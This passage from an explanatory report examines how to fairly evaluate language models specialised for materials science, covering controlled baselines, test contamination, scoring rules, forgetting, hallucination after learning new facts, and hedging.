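The specialised and ordinary models should have the same starting weights, prompts, temperature, reply-length limit and marking program. A different starting model can itself change the result. When Mishra and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 similar materials training, the specialised LLaMA 2 was better at reading tables and generating crystal structures, although LLaMA 3 had been the stronger model before the training. They suspect that very long pretraining makes a model harder to adapt. Comparing the specialised LLaMA 2 with an ordinary LLaMA 3 would therefore mix the effect of specialisation with the effect of the starting model.

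A specialised model and the general model it is compared with should also have had the same later training. If a model trained on research papers and then on exam-style questions beats its base model, either step could be responsible. To find out what the papers contributed, developers need a second version of the base model trained only on the exam-style questions. Mishra and colleagues came close to this by fine-tuning Meta's original models on the same tasks as their own.

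*DARWIN 1.5* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2024) separated the training steps more fully. It compared four ways of training LLaMA-7B to predict properties of molecules and materials. The baseline was fine-tuning on one task at a time. Compared with that, training the model first on questions and answers drawn from papers improved its numerical predictions by an average of 6.6%, training it on all 22 tasks together improved them by 14.3%, and doing both improved them by 15.5%. The questions and answers therefore added only about one percentage point when the model was also trained on all the tasks together. These tests measured property prediction, so the gains from each step could be different on an exam.

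Developers should keep the test questions out of the training data, and preferably the studies they are based on too. Training on similar questions is a subtler problem. Mishra and colleagues trained their LLaMat models on 1,585 questions from the civil and chemical engineering papers of GATE, the Indian exam series that MaScQA's questions come from. This is a reasonable way to teach a model engineering, but a high MaScQA score would partly reflect practice with the exam's style.

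The evaluator should also test abilities that the specialised training did not target. When Mishra and colleagues left mathematics problems out of the fine-tuning data, their models failed at elementary arithmetic, though they still handled language reasonably well. An exam that only tested recall would miss this loss, so it should include questions like the earlier copper one, which requires a subtraction and a multiplication.

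### BioinspiredLLM's exam

Luu and Buehler wrote their own exam for BioinspiredLLM because there was no established test of biological materials. It has 100 multiple-choice questions: 40 general, 40 on particular species, 10 comparing biological with synthetic materials and 10 on numerical values. The model answered 82 correctly, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 88%.

The comparison met several of the conditions. Llama 2, Orca 2 and the specialised version of each took the same exam with the same settings, and each specialised version scored higher than its base model. This is good evidence that the training improved recall of this literature.

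It is weaker evidence about anything else, because the exam and the training data overlap. Luu and Buehler based the questions on strongly worded claims in 17 cited works. At least two of these were also among the 1,034 training papers, since they are in a searchable database built from the training set. The overlap is probably larger, because the training papers came from a search of the same small field. Luu and Buehler published the full list of papers, so a reader can check the other 15.

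Overlap is acceptable in a test of recall, which is what Luu and Buehler call this exam, but it makes the 82% a poor guide to how the model would do on papers it had never trained on. They tried one such case, on jackfruit thorns. The model suggested that the thorns absorb energy and help control cracks, and a study published after the training data was collected supported both ideas. But this is a single example, and Luu and Buehler do not report what Orca 2 would have suggested.

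They also report that the score can rise to about 90%. They got this figure by re-asking the questions the model had answered incorrectly, with a prompt such as "Think step by step". About 8 of the 18 wrong answers became right. Because they did not re-ask the other 82 questions, the score could only stay the same or rise. If the questions have four options, blind guessing on the 18 would have turned four or five into right answers and raised the score to 86% or 87%.

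A fair test of the new prompt would use it on all 100 questions. If it corrected 8 wrong answers but made 5 right ones wrong, the score would be 85%. The 90% is a reasonable estimate of how often the model can reach the right answer when somebody tells it which answers were wrong, which a user without the answer key can't do.

The numerical questions matter most to an engineer, but the test has only ten. Even a perfect score on ten questions would be compatible with a true accuracy of 72%. The four models without access to the database did poorly on them. This is unsurprising for BioinspiredLLM, because the prompt for writing its training answers excluded numbers. Searching the database helped, and BioinspiredLLM with the database had the top score in every category.

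However, Luu and Buehler did not test Orca 2 with the same database. Retrieved passages can help a general-purpose model too, as they did in the MSQA tests. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the specialised training is still useful once a model can look things up.

### What the materials data added to LLaMat

LLaMat had far more training text than BioinspiredLLM. Mishra and colleagues used more than 30 billion tokens, about 94% of them from some 4 million papers. To limit forgetting, they included about 3% general text of the kind used to train the original models.

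The LLaMat models beat Meta's original models on most materials-language tasks, such as picking out the names of materials in a sentence or classifying a paragraph, even after the originals had been fine-tuned on the same tasks. They also beat the commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that comparison is less fair because the commercial models had not been fine-tuned on the tasks. On tables, the commercial models did about as well as LLaMat, whose advantage came mainly from one type of table with specialised notation.

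Mishra and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMat on general questions and mathematics, then added materials-specific instructions, including the data used to train HoneyBee. The added instructions did not significantly improve its performance on either materials or English tasks, although the same data had clearly improved LLaMA 2 in an earlier study. LLaMA 2 may have improved largely because it learned to follow instructions, a skill that models can gain just as well from general data. LLaMat had also already been trained on millions of materials papers, so it may have had less left to learn from the instructions.

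For information extraction, Mishra and colleagues scored only replies that a program could read as structured data, and no person checked the results. If a model gave 60 readable replies out of 100 and 54 of them were right, it would score 90% under this rule, but 54% if unreadable replies counted as wrong. If specialised training changes how often replies are readable, the models with and without that training are scored on different sets of questions.

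Lu, Luu and Buehler (2024), in *Fine-tuning large language models for domain adaptation*, treat the choice of training steps as the main question. They compare continued pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and two methods that train a model to prefer one reply over another. They also study merging, which combines the weights of two trained models. A common formula for merging is

w = [sin((1 − t)Ω) w₀ + sin(tΩ) w₁] / sin Ω,

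where w₀ and w₁ are the two sets of weights, Ω is the angle between them and t, from 0 to 1, sets how far the result moves towards the second model. Developers can use it to blend a specialised model with its original and recover some of the original's ability to hold a conversation. The phrase "specialised model" can therefore cover several quite different procedures, and a gain from one is little guide to the others.

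### FrontierMat-Model

Chen and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons when they specialised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They first continued its pretraining on 10.94 billion tokens. Papers on composites and two-dimensional materials made up 78.5% of the mixture, and 20% was replay, general text included to prevent forgetting. In trials on smaller models, 10% replay was not enough, and models trained without replay steadily got worse at Chinese, mathematics and code.

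The model was then fine-tuned on about 133,000 samples. In a final step, small modules added to the model were trained to reproduce the answers a frozen copy gave when it could read relevant evidence. The finished model must answer without that evidence.

Chen and colleagues gave the original and specialised models identical prompts and settings, and averaged 16 replies to each FrontierMat problem.

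| Test | Original Qwen | FrontierMat-Model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMat | 36.7% | 55.4% | +18.7 |
| MSQA, yes/no | 65.2% | 73.8% | +8.6 |
| MatSciBench, text only | 58.4% | 72.4% | +14.0 |
| MaScQA | 94.8% | 94.9% | +0.1 |
| MMLU | 84.8% | 82.5% | −2.3 |
| Average of six general tests, including MMLU | 79.0% | 79.8% | +0.8 |

The specialised model's 55.4% is level with GPT-6-Astra's 53.7% (95% interval 48.9% to 58.4%). This is a strong result for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights at a time.

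Nearly 16 of the 18.7 points gained on FrontierMat came from the 232 problems with several correct options, where the score rose from 16.1% to 38.3%. The score on the 98 problems with a single correct option, calculated from these figures and the overall scores, rose from about 85% to 96%.

The marking rule for those problems favours short answers, since a single correct letter scores 0.5 and any wrong letter reduces the mark to 0. The problems have 2.33 correct options on average, so choosing one letter at random would score about 19% (0.5 × 2.33/6) if every problem had six options, and more if some had four. The original Qwen scored lower, at 16.1%. Since the lowest mark above 0 is 0.5, at least two thirds of its replies must have scored 0.

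The fine-tuning data gave the model practice at questions with several correct options. It included 9,000 materials questions, some of this kind, and another 3,400 items that Chen and colleagues describe as "format-aligned". After fine-tuning, the model chose every correct option plus a wrong one on 5% of such problems, compared with 19% for GPT-6-Astra. The lower rate could reflect better judgement about evidence or a learned habit of choosing fewer options. Chen and colleagues left the original Qwen out of their error analysis, so its rate is unknown.

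To separate the two explanations, the developers could fine-tune the original model on the same number of questions in the same format but from another field, such as geology. Any improvement on FrontierMat would then come from the format. Xie and colleagues built a similar control for property prediction by keeping the names of materials in some training data and replacing the property values with random numbers.

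The original Qwen's cut-off replies are a smaller concern. If they had been finished and had scored as well as the rest, its score on problems with several correct options would have risen by only about 1.3 points.

The results on other teams' tests are better evidence that the model improved. It solved about 144 more of MatSciBench's 1,025 text-only problems, a gain of 14 points. Practice at multiple-choice questions cannot explain this gain, because MatSciBench has no answer options. On MSQA, the model got about 151 more of the 1,757 questions right. Both gains are far larger than chance would produce. The original model already scored too high on MaScQA for that test to show an improvement.

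Even these gains may not come from materials knowledge. Around 100,000 of the fine-tuning samples covered general skills such as mathematics, code and science reasoning, which would help with MatSciBench's calculations. Chen and colleagues did not report results for a model given the fine-tuning but not the materials papers. Their results support the claim that the whole procedure made a better materials model, but do not show how much the 2.13 million papers contributed.

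The same team built the test and the model. It fixed the answer key in advance, so nobody could adjust it to suit the result. However, the experts who reviewed the problems were research collaborators, and some co-wrote the paper. The team also designed the training around weaknesses that FrontierMat had revealed. It chose which papers to emphasise using 786 practice problems with the same mix of domains as the test. These papers were mostly about composites, which FrontierMat over-represents. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it gives this model an advantage over its competitors on FrontierMat.

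The specialised model may also have benefited from seeing the source studies in training. Chen and colleagues held back papers from 2026 onwards and a random 1% of the others, but many of FrontierMat's published sources are older than 2026. Some of the problems come from unpublished work. If the gain were equally large on those problems, recall of the published studies could not explain it.

Tests on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, show how much a gain can depend on the questions. The final training step, which used a larger model as the teacher, raised the score by 23.5 points on new questions generated in the same way as the training questions, but by 2.5 points (interval 0.5 to 4.6) on FrontierMat. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, because FrontierMat gives half marks and allowed longer replies. The model may also be too small to solve FrontierMat's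 harder problems, however it is trained. Still, a developer who had tested only on questions like those in the training set would have expected a far larger improvement.

The model's average score on six tests of general ability did not fall after specialisation, but results varied by test. Its score on MMLU fell by 2.3 points, which is more than 300 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions and unlikely to be chance. A gain of 4.4 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, outweighed that loss. The average of the other five tests barely changed. None of the six tests measures whether the model expresses uncertainty when it lacks the answer.

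### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Materials papers contain many facts that a base model does not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know. They used Google's PaLM 2 and simple questions about people, places and organisations, such as where a town is located.

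The researchers first asked the base model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They labelled a fact known if the model answered correctly at least once and unknown if it never did. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If Gekhman and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the models had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones did little harm. With longer training, the models learned them all and got worse on the test questions. The following formula fitted the results well:

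accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should have an accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower its accuracy to about 36.4%.

For some facts, the base model's most likely answer was always correct. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of test questions about facts of this kind. With early stopping, the figure was 95.6%. After long training on well-known facts, it was 98.4%.

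Gekhman and colleagues treat these errors as hallucinations because the model gives a false answer to a question it could previously answer. They measured only whether answers were right, not whether the model invented reasons for them. They also fine-tuned on short questions, and the effect may be different for continued pretraining on whole papers, as with LLaMat. Their result is most relevant to models like BioinspiredLLM, which learned from question-answer pairs about a specialised literature.

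An evaluator can look for this kind of loss without repeating the experiment, by checking which questions in a paired comparison the base model got right and the specialised model got wrong. In the earlier example with 50 questions, there were three of these, even though the specialised model got six more right overall. If they are basic questions, such as whether smaller grains strengthen copper, the training may have damaged knowledge that a user would take for granted.

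*Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which fine-tuning a model on facts it probably already knew improved its accuracy and preserved its earlier knowledge. This suggests using fine-tuning to teach a model how to answer and supplying new measurements through a searchable database.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings about how the errors arise. When a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it tends to imitate the replies it learned for unfamiliar training examples. After a model learns a new fact, it also becomes more likely to produce the words of that fact in unrelated contexts.

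Both findings suggest how specialised training could lead a model to fabricate mechanisms. If every unfamiliar example in the training set has a confident, detailed answer, the model may learn to answer any unfamiliar question that way. A model trained heavily on steel might also mention iron carbide when asked about copper, as in reply 5. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not involve materials science.

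### Sounding like an expert

Specialised training can change a model's style before it changes the model's knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues tracked style and knowledge separately in medicine in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026). They continued pretraining eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on German medical text, saving 18 versions of each during training. They then merged each version with the original model to preserve its conversational ability.

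They measured knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions. For the quality of free-text replies, they had GPT-5 mini compare each version's answers to 216 prompts with the original model's. They then fitted a curve to each set of results and calculated how much training it took to reach 90% of the total gain.

| Measure | Median training needed for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|
| Preference of the grading model | 1.7 billion tokens |
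| Change in the words the model uses | 1.9 billion tokens |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 3.5 billion tokens |

The second row measures how far the mix of tokens in the replies has moved from the original model's, which is a useful check because it does not depend on a grading model. GPT-5 mini also scored individual qualities of each reply. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training.

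The evidence for the difference in timing is only suggestive. Only six models had clear enough curves for both measures, and preference levelled off first in five of them (p = 0.06). No medical expert read the replies, and GPT-5 mini's judgements of facts are limited by its own knowledge. The study also covers only small models from one family.

Another of its tests supports this. On 180 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher than their originals, and they were the two with the clearest gains on the multiple-choice questions. Style apparently counted for less under the physicians' criteria than in GPT-5 mini's overall preferences.

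Doll and colleagues conclude that a briefly trained model can sound authoritative without the knowledge to match. If this is also true in materials science, a grading model that compares explanations could favour a specialised model too early in its training. Checking each claim in the explanations would help, because fluent use of terms such as "load transfer" would not count as evidence.

### Hedging and fabricated mechanisms

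Chen, Mishra, Luu, Xie, Doll and their colleagues all measured some form of accuracy or quality, but none reported how often a model hedged, or gave a fabricated mechanism for a correct answer, before and after specialisation. These projects therefore provide no direct evidence that specialisation makes either fault more or less common.

Luu and Buehler asked three models how water affects the mechanics of a horse's hoof. Llama 2 digressed into advice on diet and grooming, and Orca 2 never clearly stated the trend. BioinspiredLLM, the specialised model, answered that a wet hoof is more pliable and a dry one more likely to fracture. Its answer was correct and more direct than the others, but this was only one question, chosen by the model's developers.

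The models were also asked five times for a list of impact-resistant biological materials. Llama 2 included Kevlar and titanium, which are not biological. BioinspiredLLM most often named crustacean shells, a choice that published studies support. This suggests that specialisation can reduce one kind of false claim, but asking for a list of materials does not test whether a model makes false claims about mechanisms.

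The closest evidence on confidence comes from Venugopal and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning made models' answers on naming tasks more consistent than their accuracy justified. They did not examine the wording of the answers.

The way developers prepare training data could affect both hedging and unsupported claims. Research papers are full of cautious phrases such as "may contribute to", so training on the raw text might make a model hedge more. Luu and Buehler instead had Llama 2 turn the papers into question-answer pairs with succinct answers, which can easily drop a "may". A model trained on these answers could learn to state tentative findings as facts. An expert could check whether Llama 2 dropped hedges by comparing a sample of papers with their question-answer pairs, which would take only a few hours.

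Chen and colleagues' procedure carries a different risk. They kept generated reasoning for their materials questions only if the final answer exactly matched the key, so faulty reasoning could remain in the training data. Reply 5, with its iron carbide film, would pass because it chooses B. Other parts of the procedure gave the model evidence or expert-style explanations to learn from, which could have the opposite effect. Only comparing explanations from before and after the training could show which effect was stronger.

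Such a check has to allow for the specialised model's extra correct answers, which probably include answers to harder questions. Suppose the base model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, 7 of them with flawed reasons, and the specialised model answers 82 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasons. The share of correct answers with flawed reasons rises from 10% to about 15%, so the specialised model's explanations seem worse.

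Now suppose both models answered the same 66 questions correctly, and each gave a flawed reason for 6 of them, a rate of 9%. The specialised model's other 6 flawed reasons all come from the 16 questions that only it got right. Its explanations are no worse than the base model's on the questions both got right, but more than a third of its new correct answers have flawed reasons. A developer would want to know both facts, which the overall rates of 10% and 15% don't show.

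Hedges should also be counted separately for right and wrong answers. If the base model hedges 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and the specialised model hedges 10% of each, the specialised model sounds surer, but users can't judge from either model's hedges whether an answer is right. If the specialised model instead hedged 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, its hedges would be a useful warning.
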